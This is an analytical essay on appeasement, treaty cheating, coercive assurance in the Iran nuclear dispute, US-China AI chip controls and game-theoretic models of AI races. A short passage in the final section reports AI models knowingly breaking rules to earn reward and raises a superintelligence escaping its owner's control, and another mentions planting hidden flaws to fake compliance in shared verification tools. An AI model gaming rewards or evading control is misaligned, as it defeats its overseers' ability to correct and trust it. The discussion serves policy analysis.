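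At Munich on 30 September 1938, Britain, France and Italy agreed to let Germany annex the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia. The Czechs lost about a fifth of their country, including most of their border fortifications. In March 1939 Hitler occupied the rest of the Czech lands and seized enough equipment for 15 infantry divisions.

For a while the Munich agreement made Neville Chamberlain, now prime minister, less willing to rearm. On 31 October he told the Cabinet that people had put too much emphasis on rearmament since the agreement, and that he hoped for eventual arms limitation. He also resisted conscription and a ministry to organise military supplies until after Hitler had broken the agreement. These delays probably hurt the army most. Aircraft factories kept expanding, and in the first half of 1939 they delivered about 10 per cent more planes than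 planned.

### Was Britain buying time?

In *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* (2008), Ripsman and Levy argued that British leaders understood the Nazi threat and appeased Hitler mainly to gain time, rather than because they naively hoped to satisfy him, as is usually thought. They argued that governments appease for three reasons: to settle a rival's grievances, to remove a lesser threat so that they can concentrate on a greater one, or to gain time to rearm and find allies. British leaders thought the balance of power had already moved in Germany's favour by 1936, and expected rearmament to reverse this shift by the end of the decade.

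If this is right, British leaders should have expected a war and used each concession to arm faster. Some evidence fits this view. Ten days before Munich, General Hastings Ismay, a senior military adviser, wrote that if war had to come, it would be better to fight in six to twelve months' time. Chamberlain stressed the need for military power both in public and in private letters to his sisters. Pischedda (2022), in *The Appeasement Puzzle and Competition Neglect*, takes this consistency as a sign that Chamberlain was not just trying to placate his critics.

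Other evidence suggests that Chamberlain misread Hitler. After their first meeting in September 1938, he told one of his sisters that Hitler seemed to be a man who would keep his word. Lord Swinton, a former air secretary, later recalled that when he offered to support the Munich agreement as a way to gain time for rearmament, Chamberlain replied that he had made peace. Grimwood (1996), in *Aftermath of Munich Strategic priorities in British rearmament October 1938*, concluded that Chamberlain's main aim was to prevent a war rather than postpone one. The official history describes a similar aim across the government. Until late 1938, the government's programmes were meant mostly to deter Germany and reassure the public, and it did not plan for a land war in Europe until the spring of 1939.

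The political scientist Christopher Layne took a middle position in 2008, summarised by Pischedda, arguing that Chamberlain was buying time to make Britain strong enough to avoid war altogether. British bombers would threaten Germany, and air defences would prevent a quick German victory, so Hitler would eventually have to negotiate. Layne's account fits Chamberlain better than Ripsman and Levy's, which better describes his military advisers. Chamberlain still seriously misread Hitler, who was willing to risk a general war.

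### Who gained from the delay

Britain was much better prepared in September 1939 than it had been at the time of Munich, but so was Germany. In the table, the British figures come from Engelsberg Ideas and the others from Pischedda.

| | Autumn 1938 | Autumn 1939 |
|---|---|---|
| British fighter squadrons with the most modern aircraft | 6 of 26 | 26 of 39 |
| British troops for France | about 40,000 planned | more than 150,000 sent |
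| French divisions for each German one on the western front | 5 | 2.5 |
| German armoured divisions | 3 | 6 |

Britain also completed a chain of radar stations along the coast, and in September 1939 its monthly aircraft production overtook Germany's for the first time. But by Pischedda's calculation, Germany's stock of military aircraft had grown by 179 per cent since Munich and Britain's by 91 per cent, so the Royal Air Force was about a third smaller relative to the Luftwaffe than it had been at Munich. On a wider index of military, industrial and population strength, Germany's share of the great powers' total rose from 14 to 24 per cent between 1934 and 1939, and Britain's from 9.5 to 13 per cent.

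The best argument that the delay was worthwhile is that fighters and radar saved Britain in 1940. But Pischedda, drawing on the historian Williamson Murray, points out that Germany could not have sustained a bombing campaign against Britain in 1938, because its fighters could not have reached Britain from German bases and unescorted bombers were very vulnerable. To bomb Britain effectively, Germany first had to conquer France or Belgium. The delay made that conquest easier, partly because Germany took over Czech weapons, raw materials and arms factories. Murray thought that Germany would otherwise have lacked the resources to rearm as far as it did by 1940, according to HistoryNet. An essay for the International Churchill Society (2015) also rejects the assumption, common among defenders of Munich, that Germany would have beaten the Czechs and then the French just as fast a year earlier.

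Germany therefore gained more military strength from the delay, but this does not show that Britain should have fought in 1938. France was unlikely to attack then, and nobody knew what Stalin would do, although Peden's *Churchill, Chamberlain and Appeasement* recounts Winston Churchill's later claim that Britain, France and the Soviet Union could "easily" have stopped Hitler. The British public and the governments of Canada, Australia and South Africa were also much more willing to fight after Hitler had broken his word, so the delay left Britain and its empire more united. That gain is hard to weigh against Germany's gain in military strength.

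Pischedda blames the mistake on "competition neglect", the tendency to focus on one's own progress and overlook a competitor's. British leaders saw that their forces would be stronger in a year but did not ask often enough whether Germany's would grow faster. He finds evidence of this neglect in British decisions of 1937 and 1938, and no support for the alternative explanation that leaders compared the two sides but miscalculated. However, the Air Staff repeatedly warned ministers about German air strength, so at least some officials were making the comparison.

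### A treaty without inspectors

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972 and then secretly expanded the programme that the treaty required it to end. A nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat, did much of the work, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty provided for no inspections. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

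In 1979 an anthrax outbreak near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. The US government asked for an explanation the following year, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Some American scientists found this plausible, and the argument lasted years. Western governments got much better evidence of a Soviet biological weapons programme in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet institute, defected to Britain. George H. W. Bush and Margaret Thatcher pressed Gorbachev about the programme privately but kept quiet in public, partly to protect their wider relationship with him. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

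The Soviet government had therefore cheated for 17 years before its rivals had strong proof. But the United States gave up little by signing the treaty, because President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in November 1969. He thought American nuclear weapons were a sufficient deterrent, so Washington would probably have given up the biological ones without the treaty. In the arithmetic above, the American result when the other side cheated was much closer to 2 than to 1. The breach would have mattered far more in a war, because Western countries had made few preparations against such weapons. Even after the treaty failed, it gave Washington and London a legal basis for demanding that Moscow close the programme.

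### American engagement with China

After the Cold War the United States traded with China, educated many of its scientists and supported its entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001. The United States also kept its alliances and forces in Asia in case China became hostile. China's economy grew from about $1.3 trillion in 2001 to about $18 trillion in 2021, and its armed forces became the main rival to America's.

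The political scientist Aaron Friedberg argued in *Getting China Wrong* (2022) that American engagement with China was a gamble that failed. Leaders hoped that trade would make China more liberal and more content with the international order. In Friedberg's view, they underestimated the Communist Party's determination to stay in power, and the party used its new wealth and technology to tighten its control and build up its military.

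Alastair Iain Johnston of Harvard had already challenged arguments of this kind in *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China* (2019). He argued that critics exaggerated how far American officials had expected engagement to make China democratic. He also denied that China faced a single international order that it could accept or reject, since China supported some parts and opposed others. For example, China joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and in 1996 signed the treaty banning nuclear tests.

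The two disagree more about China's aims than about its strength. Foreign companies clearly helped China to modernise. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, write that American joint ventures significantly boosted its technology industry, and give semiconductors as a prime example. The benefits went both ways. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research centre in Beijing introduced deep residual networks, a way of building neural networks that researchers around the world adopted.

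Friedberg is more convincing about the Chinese Communist Party's goals at home and its growing military ambition, while Johnston is more convincing about what officials promised and how China acted on particular issues. Neither can show what China would have done if the United States had shut it out. Europe and Japan might have traded with it anyway, leaving the United States with a rival almost as strong and probably more hostile. Friedberg's case is therefore strongest for advanced technology that only the United States and a few allies could supply.

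### Chip sales and shared safety research

Advanced AI chips are technology of that kind, so selling them to China is the clearest way engagement could weaken the American position. Each chip also adds proportionally more to the weaker side's compute. If American companies have six times as much compute as Chinese ones, moving 1 per cent of the American total to China would increase China's compute by 6 per cent. Supporters of sales reply that the income pays for American research and that Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia's chips have less reason to buy Huawei's. This argument is stronger for older chips, which China can nearly match, than for the newest ones. It also depends on Beijing letting Chinese companies remain reliant on an American supplier, which it has shown little interest in doing.

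Delaying export controls can do lasting damage. If Washington postponed a new rule for three months before a summit, Chinese companies could spend those months buying chips they would use for years. But Washington did not delay its November 2026 chip rule for the Shenzhen summit.

Losing public support is less of a problem in AI than it was in the 1930s. Private companies pay for most American AI development, so they can continue even if talks with China make voters less anxious. Talks are more likely to affect government spending on cyber defence and military AI than to affect the chip controls, which Congress strongly supports.

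Joint safety research can leak technology in less obvious ways. Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks: the work may make AI more powerful everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to plant hidden weaknesses in shared tools. Training models on human feedback, for instance, began partly as safety research and also made the models more useful. Two governments studying how AI could attack a power grid might have to tell each other how their grids work.

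Bucknall and colleagues favour cooperation on verification methods and shared protocols over research infrastructure and tests of models. A protocol, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mostly records what both sides already know. Verification research can be limited to checking claims, such as how much compute a training run used, without teaching anyone to build a better model. A hostile partner might still build a secret way to fake compliance into the verification tools, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing them openly and paying outsiders to find flaws.

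The United States made a similar distinction in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons, and both countries were safer if neither had an accidental launch.

Sheehan thinks the two governments can also share methods of testing for dangerous abilities, and calls such talks "delicate but doable". He accepts that working out how to test for an ability can come close to working out how to build it. He suggests that officials discuss their general approach if the details are too risky to share. Chinese research on the safety of the most advanced models is newer than American research, so the United States would probably reveal more at first. But it could learn from China's experience running a national system for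 registering and testing models.

Sheehan's reply works well for how often to test a model, who should do it, and what a developer should do when a model fails. It is less reassuring about the tests themselves, because questions that measure whether a model can help design a pathogen contain expert knowledge, and a developer can use a test of hacking skill to train a model to hack better. Results are sensitive too. If American officials said their hardest cyber test had become too easy, their Chinese counterparts would learn something about unreleased American models. The safest exchange would therefore cover procedures and kinds of danger, but not the questions or the scores of unreleased models.

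Cheating on an AI limit could do much more damage than the Soviet breach of the 1972 convention, because the United States had little use for biological weapons but would be giving up something valuable if it slowed its AI development. A government could hide a training run among ordinary commercial computing, as Biopreparat hid military work among civilian research. The United States might find cheating harder to conceal than China would, because it has a freer press and companies whose employees often talk to reporters. Sheehan warns against trading looser chip controls for Chinese promises on safety, since safety work done as a half-hearted concession would not succeed.

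## How pressure can wreck negotiations

A government worried about conceding too much can rely on pressure instead. But its rival has little reason to give way unless it believes the pressure will then stop. Convincing the rival of this is called the assurance problem, and it is often especially hard for powerful states.

### Why a threat needs a way out

The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1966 that "one more step and I shoot" is a useful threat only if the other person also expects to be safe after stopping. Suppose that complying with a demand would cost a rival c, and that the threatened punishment would cost it d. The rival expects punishment with probability t if it defies the demand and u if it complies. It should comply only if

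(t − u) × d > c.

If c is 4, d is 10, t is 0.9 and u is 0.2, the left-hand side is 7 and the rival complies. The threatening state might try to strengthen its threat by recruiting allies and passing sanctions laws that are hard to repeal. If this raises t to 1 but also raises u to 0.7, the left-hand side falls to 3 and the rival defies. Doubling the punishment would make it comply again, so a very severe threat can work with little assurance. But if the rival expects the same punishment whatever it does, no punishment is severe enough to make it comply.

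*Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly, 2024) calls this trade-off the assurance dilemma, and *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) tests the idea on nuclear disputes with South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. A state that promises to hold off if its rival complies may be lying, and plan to attack once the rival has disarmed. Even a sincere state may fail to end the punishment. If it has tied several demands to the same sanctions, meeting one demand brings no relief. Its allies or legislature may keep punishing the rival after the government is satisfied. A concession may also expose past misconduct and lead to new demands. In the 1990s Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and stopped cooperating.

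In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro tested whether a state's strength makes its assurances harder to believe. In March 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans to imagine that China was demanding US recognition of its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. Some respondents read that China was militarily superior in the region, and others that the United States was. Some read that China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam, and others that it had later demanded more from Vietnam.

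Chinese superiority raised respondents' belief in the threat by about 0.45 points on a five-point scale, but lowered by about 0.2 points their confidence that China would stop if it got its way. A record of restraint raised that confidence by about 0.35 points without making the threat less believable. It also made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist.

Strength still helped China on balance, because it added more credibility to the threat than it took from the assurance. The experiment therefore supports the idea that strength makes assurances less credible, but not the stronger claim that powerful states fail because they are powerful. Cebul and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that extra strength could backfire where the rival already believes the threat, which fairly describes many American disputes.

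### The dual-track approach to Iran

American and European officials combined sanctions with talks over Iran's nuclear programme, a policy they called a dual-track approach. The dispute is mainly about enrichment, which raises the proportion of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations use uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, and bombs usually need about 90 per cent. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to either level.

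In 2002 the world learned that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The next year the United States invaded Iraq, and a senior American official, asked what Iran should learn from the war, replied, "Take a number." Iran halted an organised project to build five nuclear warheads, though it secretly continued some of the research. It also suspended enrichment during talks with Britain, France and Germany. Iran made these concessions even though the United States had offered no assurance, so Pauly accepts that the theory fails this test. In the formula above, d was large enough to make up for a small difference between t and u.

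The European talks collapsed in 2005. The United States had stayed out of them and opposed any enrichment in Iran, so Iranian leaders could not expect a deal with the Europeans to restrain Washington. In June 2006 the United States, Russia and China joined the three European governments in making a new offer. A final agreement might allow Iran an enrichment plant, but Iran had to suspend enrichment before negotiating. Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, said security assurances were "not on the table". Iran refused to suspend, and the UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions that December. Iran had fewer than 200 working centrifuges in 2003, and by 2013 it had installed about 19,000.

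Sanctions hurt Iran much more after 2010. The European Union stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012, and Iranian banks lost access to the main international payments network. Iran's crude oil exports fell by half between 2011 and 2013, and its economy shrank by 9 per cent between 2012 and 2014.

American and Iranian officials began meeting secretly in Oman in the summer of 2012. Hassan Rouhani won Iran's presidency in June 2013 after promising to seek relief from sanctions. That year, Washington offered to consider allowing Iran a small, closely monitored enrichment programme. Under an interim deal in November, Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 per cent, agreed to get rid of its uranium enriched to 20 per cent and installed no new centrifuges. In return it received limited relief, including access to $7 billion of its frozen money.

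The final agreement followed on 14 July 2015. It let Iran keep 6,104 centrifuges for ten years and enrich uranium with 5,060 of them. Iran also agreed to redesign a reactor that could have produced plutonium, and to let inspectors track its uranium from the mills onwards.

| | Before the interim deal or final agreement | Limit under the 2015 agreement | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment | 20% | 3.67% for 15 years | 60% |
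| Stock of enriched uranium | about 10,000 kg | 300 kg for 15 years | about 9,900 kg, including some 440 kg at 60% |
| Time needed to enrich enough for one bomb | 2 to 3 months | at least a year | a week or two |

### How Washington made relief believable

American negotiators reduced each of the doubts that Pauly describes. They separated the nuclear dispute from those over missiles, terrorism and human rights, and promised to lift only the sanctions related to the nuclear programme. This required a workaround for Iran's central bank, which Washington had officially sanctioned for money laundering. The negotiators kept the money-laundering label but reconnected the bank to the payments network.

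Congress was a harder problem. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in a letter that a future president could cancel an agreement with "the stroke of a pen". The Obama administration then negotiated a law under which opponents would in practice need two thirds of both houses to block the agreement. The law passed two months before the negotiators finished. The administration also worked to prevent an Israeli attack, at one point sending a different official to Israel every week so that a strike during a visit would embarrass the Israeli government.

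Finally, the agreement did not require Iran to confess to all its weapons work before 2003. Jake Sullivan, one of the American officials who opened the Oman talks, said of that work that "they knew that we knew". Iran could therefore accept inspections without giving its opponents much new evidence against it.

The timing fits Pauly's argument, but much of the evidence comes from interviews with American officials who wanted to defend the agreement, and few records of Iran's decisions are available. Sanctions relief also proved less valuable than Iran had hoped, even before the United States withdrew.

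### Withdrawal and war

In May 2018 President Trump left the 2015 agreement, although Iran was complying with it. His administration restored the sanctions and issued twelve demands, which again combined the nuclear programme with missiles and Iran's regional policy. Iran stayed within the nuclear limits for about a year, then began breaking them in stages. Its oil exports fell below half a million barrels a day in 2020, compared with just over a million at their lowest before the agreement. Iran expanded enrichment instead of conceding, and by April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

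President Biden tried to revive the agreement. By the sixth round of talks in 2021, the two sides had settled most technical questions, but Iran wanted a guarantee that the United States would not leave again under a later president. An American official called this "a reasonable-sounding demand that no real democracy can make".

Trump reopened talks with Iran in 2025. According to The Jerusalem Post (2026), they had stalled over his demand that Iran give up uranium enrichment on its own soil. Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, two days before the next planned round, and the United States then bombed three nuclear sites. Talks resumed in February 2026, but on February 28 the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

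A ceasefire in April led to a memorandum in June. PBS News' *What's in the agreement to end the U.S. war in Iran* reports that Iran affirmed it would not develop nuclear weapons, and that the United States agreed to end sanctions and release Iranian assets. The two sides had 60 days to decide what would happen to the enriched uranium. On the day the period began, Vice President JD Vance said a final deal would also ban enrichment and limit the range of Iran's missiles, according to Iran International's *US says Iran deal will end enrichment, destroy uranium stocks, cap missiles* (2026).

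The ceasefire broke down about two weeks after Pakistan announced the agreement. Washington blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and retaliated, as Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) recounts. The August deadline passed without a deal. In November Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, asked what the point of an agreement was "if it is violated two months later and war resumes", according to Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’*. By early December Iran still had the Strait of Hormuz closed, and the US navy was blockading Iran. Araghchi said talks could resume if Washington was serious, according to Global Times' *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026).

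### Did sanctions bring Iran to terms?

Supporters of sanctions argue that they forced Iran to negotiate in 2012 and accept strict limits in 2015. Others argue that talks progressed only when Washington accepted some uranium enrichment by Iran. Comparing the periods helps test both claims.

| Period | Pressure | American position on enrichment | Grounds to expect lasting relief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
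| 2003–05 | Fear of invasion | None | Weak | Temporary suspension |
| 2006–09 | Moderate sanctions | Possible, after a suspension | Weak | More centrifuges |
| 2012–15 | Severe sanctions | Limited enrichment | Moderate | Agreement |
| 2018–20 | Severe sanctions | None | Weak | Iran broke the limits |
| 2021–22 | Severe sanctions | Limited enrichment | Weak | No agreement |
| 2025–26 | Sanctions and war | Usually none | Weak | A memorandum, then more fighting |

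Severe sanctions were clearly not enough by themselves, but the economic evidence suggests that they mattered in 2012, since the first secret meeting took place under Rouhani's hardline predecessor, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad. President Obama's friendlier approach in 2009, before the harshest sanctions, achieved very little.

Pauly doubts that the offer on enrichment was decisive, because the six powers had already held out the possibility in 2006 and Iran had not responded. But the 2006 offer required Iran to stop enriching first and trust the others to let it restart. The 2013 deal let Iran keep enriching up to 5 per cent while it negotiated, which was a large difference for a government that expected betrayal.

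Iran had also shown interest in limits before the UN imposed any sanctions. In March 2005 it proposed a stage with about 3,000 centrifuges under continuous inspection, although it wanted a much larger programme later. The Europeans turned this down. By the time the powers accepted limited enrichment, they were bargaining over 19,000 centrifuges.

The claim about enrichment is therefore better supported. Sanctions probably made Iran accept deeper cuts than it otherwise would have, but they produced a lasting agreement only when Iran could keep some enrichment and had some reason to expect sanctions relief. Six episodes in one country are too few to separate these causes fully, and no period combined weak sanctions with an unconditional offer of limited enrichment.

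Washington's position has since become hard to read. In November 2026 the Saudi channel Al Arabiya reported that Trump had agreed to enrichment at 3.67 per cent (Weiss, 2026, *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran*). The channel also reported that Washington wanted a written guarantee that Iran would not resume enrichment. Iran can hardly judge what it would have to give up in an agreement if it does not know which of these Washington wants.

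### Who keeps the pressure going

A government can impose sanctions for one purpose and find that others want to keep them for another. Wendy Sherman, the chief American negotiator in 2015, recalled that many members of Congress were reluctant to give up sanctions because they had been so successful in bringing Iran to the table. Late in Trump's first term, officials added overlapping measures to build a "sanctions wall" that his successor would struggle to remove. An earlier measure, which listed Iran's Revolutionary Guards as a terrorist organisation, became an obstacle to negotiations in 2022, when Biden refused to lift it.

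Companies can prolong the effect of sanctions by remaining cautious. American officials had encouraged the belief that the Revolutionary Guards were involved throughout Iran's economy, to frighten foreign firms away from even legal business. Those firms were still afraid after the 2015 nuclear deal. Banks that had paid billions of dollars in fines saw little reason to return to a small market. Richard Nephew, who had worked on the sanctions at the State Department, later doubted that encouraging this fear had been worthwhile.

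Pressure also encourages secrecy, which makes an agreement harder to check. Since the attacks of June 2025, Iran has refused to let inspectors into the bombed sites, and nobody outside the country could confirm what had happened to its 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to DW. That November the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, urged Iran to account for its uranium. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reported that Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on resuming inspections. Iranian leaders have good reason to fear, as Saddam did, that inspections would help an enemy attack, but a government trying to save material for a bomb would also keep inspectors out.

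Pressure can help or harm the people in a rival's government who favour talks. It helped Rouhani in 2013, because he could promise voters that negotiation would bring relief from sanctions. The American withdrawal from the nuclear deal made that promise look foolish. When Rouhani left office in August 2021, Khamenei said his government had shown that "trust in the West does not work". The hardliner Ebrahim Raisi replaced him, although Iranian authorities had helped Raisi by disqualifying his strongest opponents.

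Shine's *The Deadlock Surrounding Iran's Nuclear Program* (2025) reports that by December 2025 Iranian officials were again debating whether to negotiate, and Khamenei had decided that the Trump administration was not a suitable partner. Hindustan Times' *JD Vance meets Qatari, Emirati officials as US seeks unified message* (2026) reports that a year later President Masoud Pezeshkian still offered talks, but complained that supporters of dialogue "attacked us three times" during earlier ones. An Iranian official who wants to negotiate now has to explain why the next round will be safer.

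### Chip controls without an exit

Washington has given reasons for its AI chip controls, including China's military modernisation, but has published no condition for removing them. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. Beijing cannot satisfy such a demand, because any progress China made would count against it.

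Like the Iran sanctions, the controls are also tied to several disputes at once. In 2019, Washington restricted Huawei over alleged dealings with Iran, and restricted several Chinese AI companies over surveillance in Xinjiang. A Chinese promise to limit dangerous AI would settle neither complaint. Xi Jinping said in 2023 that Western countries led by the United States were trying to contain and suppress China. Washington insists that its controls are narrow, but it has given him little evidence that it would ease them if China showed restraint.

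Several groups would resist lifting the chip export controls. Members of Congress want to write them into law, and some American AI companies favour keeping them, though Nvidia has lobbied to sell chips to China. The controls have also given Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers customers who would once have bought from Nvidia, so these companies have reason to oppose a deal that brings Nvidia back.

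China's government wanted a domestic chip industry long before the US export controls of 2022. It set up a national investment fund in 2014 and added a third round of about $47 billion in 2024. The controls gave Chinese companies a much stronger reason to share the government's goal. As Chinese chips improve, the United States can get less in negotiations by offering to lift the controls.

Secrecy would complicate even a simple agreement to count chips. An honest Chinese count would include smuggled chips and could help American prosecutors find the suppliers. If Beijing left them out, the agreement would begin with a false declaration. The Iran talks suggest a partial remedy. Washington could tell Beijing which hidden stocks it already knows about, and promise not to punish companies for chips that China declares by a fixed date.

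Outsiders know little about arguments within the Chinese leadership, so it is hard to tell whether the controls have weakened supporters of cooperation there. The controls have not stopped Beijing from talking. But an official who recommended restraint would have to say what China would get in return, and Washington has not said what that would be.

Supporters of the controls have a good reply to most of this. They say the purpose is to deny China computing power, not to win concessions. A ban limits what Chinese companies can train whether or not Beijing trusts American promises, so it does not need conditions for lifting it. Publishing such conditions would also show China what to pretend to do. If a few years' delay is valuable in itself, a government might reasonably accept the resentment the ban causes.

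The reply works only if its supporters stop treating the same controls as leverage. If controls will continue whatever China does, t equals u in the formula above, so the controls cannot win concessions. Denial also weakens as China's own production grows, and it doesn't make a secretive rival easier to inspect.

Washington could divide the controls by purpose. It could keep the ban on chipmaking machines and the most advanced chips without promising to lift it, and publish conditions for access to rented compute, which it can withdraw. Chinese companies might receive a one-year licence to rent compute in return for inspections at named data centres, with renewal guaranteed unless Washington produced evidence of a breach. A later president could still cancel the licences, as Trump withdrew from the agreement with Iran. Beijing would therefore probably suspend its own restrictions on rare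 earths for the same period rather than repeal them.

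## What a shared danger and a technological lead change

A government that enriches uranium or buys tanks expects to stay in control of them, but developers of advanced AI cannot count on this. They train models by rewarding the behaviour they want, and a model may learn to earn the reward in ways nobody intended. Rendall and colleagues point to recent cases in which models knowingly broke their rules to get the reward. A superintelligence that escaped its owner's control could be as dangerous to the country that built it as to that country's rivals.

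This shared danger gives even an expansionist state a reason to be careful. But if the first country to build such a system would gain a decisive lead, even a security seeker has a reason to hurry.

The United States faced a similar conflict during the Manhattan Project. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and privately urged the government to wait for more calculations. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts that his team showed this was very unlikely, but that the worry lasted until after the first test. The paper suggests that the government pressed on partly because it did not know how close Germany was to a bomb.

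### How a race erodes safety

Later studies of AI races build on the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of skill between 0 and µ, then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster. The number e measures hostility, and when it is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

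Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by d and sets its safety at s. The laggard can win only by setting its own safety below s − d, so winning is worth at most s − d to it, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The laggard therefore gives up only if the leader's safety is no higher than d/e. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.2, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.2 to stay in front, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

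A strong team that knows only its own skill can be careful, because it will probably win anyway. A disaster is then likely only when both teams are weak. When each team can see the other's skill, even two strong teams will cut corners if they are closely matched. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to two teams. A higher µ means that skill matters more, relative to skimping on safety, in deciding who wins.

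| µ | Hostility (e) | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows its own skill | Risk if each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In this model, the danger is always lowest when teams have no idea where they stand, because they cannot tell whether cutting corners would help. Knowing the rival's skill usually increases the danger, but can reduce it when hostility is low and skill matters little.

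Extra competitors usually raise the risk. With five teams, µ at 2 and e at 1, it rises to 60 per cent if the teams know nothing and to 67 per cent in the other two cases. The United States and China each have several leading AI companies, so an understanding between the two governments would reduce the danger only if each also restrained competition among its own companies.

### When information helps

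Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins, but Emery-Xu and colleagues allowed for luck. In their model, a number called decisiveness determines how much a small advantage improves a country's chance of winning, and at high values a slight advantage may settle the race. Countries are more careful when decisiveness is low, because cutting corners then gains them little.

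Learning about a rival can reveal that the two sides are far apart in capability, which makes both relax, or that they are close, which makes both rush. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the calming effect is stronger unless decisiveness, or how much a higher capability score improves a country's chance of winning, is high. In one of their examples, with strong hostility, open information becomes the more dangerous condition once decisiveness passes 6. At that level, a country whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's has a 65 per cent chance of winning, and one whose score is 0.5 higher has a 95 per cent chance.

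The early history of the atomic bomb shows how a technological lead can become more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, American officials could forecast fairly accurately when a bomb would be ready, and they spent heavily to build it. A lead in AI could also become more decisive if AI systems speed up AI research, since a small lead would then grow. Rendall and colleagues think the work of AI coding agents may be an early stage of this speedup.

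Emery-Xu and colleagues' other historical examples are less convincing, though the space race fits their model well. President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme low priority until Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union was ahead, and the United States launched its own satellite about four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite South Africa, which secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without setting off a race. But South Africa had no rival of similar strength trying to build the same weapon, so secrecy may have made little difference. The missile gap partly contradicts the model, because the American buildup continued even after the United States learned that it was far ahead.

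Both models also leave out agreements. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder for rivals to build trust. Two governments could reduce this problem by choosing what to reveal. Publishing the scores of unreleased AI systems might show that the race was close and encourage both governments to hurry. Showing that a data centre was idle, or that a safety test had found a serious fault, would do less to encourage haste.

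Cooperation on safety looks more urgent if both countries run dangerous tests before either wins, because each gives up speed to be cautious but shares the benefit with its rival. If hostility is 0.9 and neither country knows its own capability, safety falls by up to 45 per cent when the loser's care matters as much as the winner's.

### How much trust restraint requires

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of intellectual work. It starts with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind, then changes the payoffs in three steps until the game becomes a stag hunt.

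Call a country's result N if neither side races, UR if it races alone, R if both race, and UN if it alone holds back. If p is the chance that the rival will hold back, holding back is worth pN + (1 − p)UN and racing is worth pUR + (1 − p)R. As long as N is greater than UR and R is greater than UN, a country should hold back if

p > (R − UN) / ((N − UR) + (R − UN)).

| Argument added at each step | N | UR | R | UN | Trust needed |
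|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | No amount is enough |
| Racing is more dangerous than its supporters think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | No amount is enough |
| Winning may not bring a decisive lead | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Certainty |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |

A race between rivals is worth less because several of its dangers remain even if engineers learn to control AI. A small group could misuse it, a frightened rival could start a war, or people could gradually hand power to AI because competition rewards them for it. Laws and institutions adapt slowly, and a faster race gives them less time to do so.

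Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see less value in racing alone because the winner might not get far enough ahead to dominate anyone. A rival could steal the leading model or learn from its answers. The winner would also gain no decisive lead if it lost control of its AI.

The last step, raising N from 3 to 5, is the weakest because it assumes that cooperation would make AI safer and reduce the risk of war, which depends on rules that both sides follow. Without that step, a country would have to be certain of its rival's restraint. If N is 4 instead of 5, the country needs 50 per cent trust. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers matters, so the 33 per cent figure is an illustration, not an estimate.

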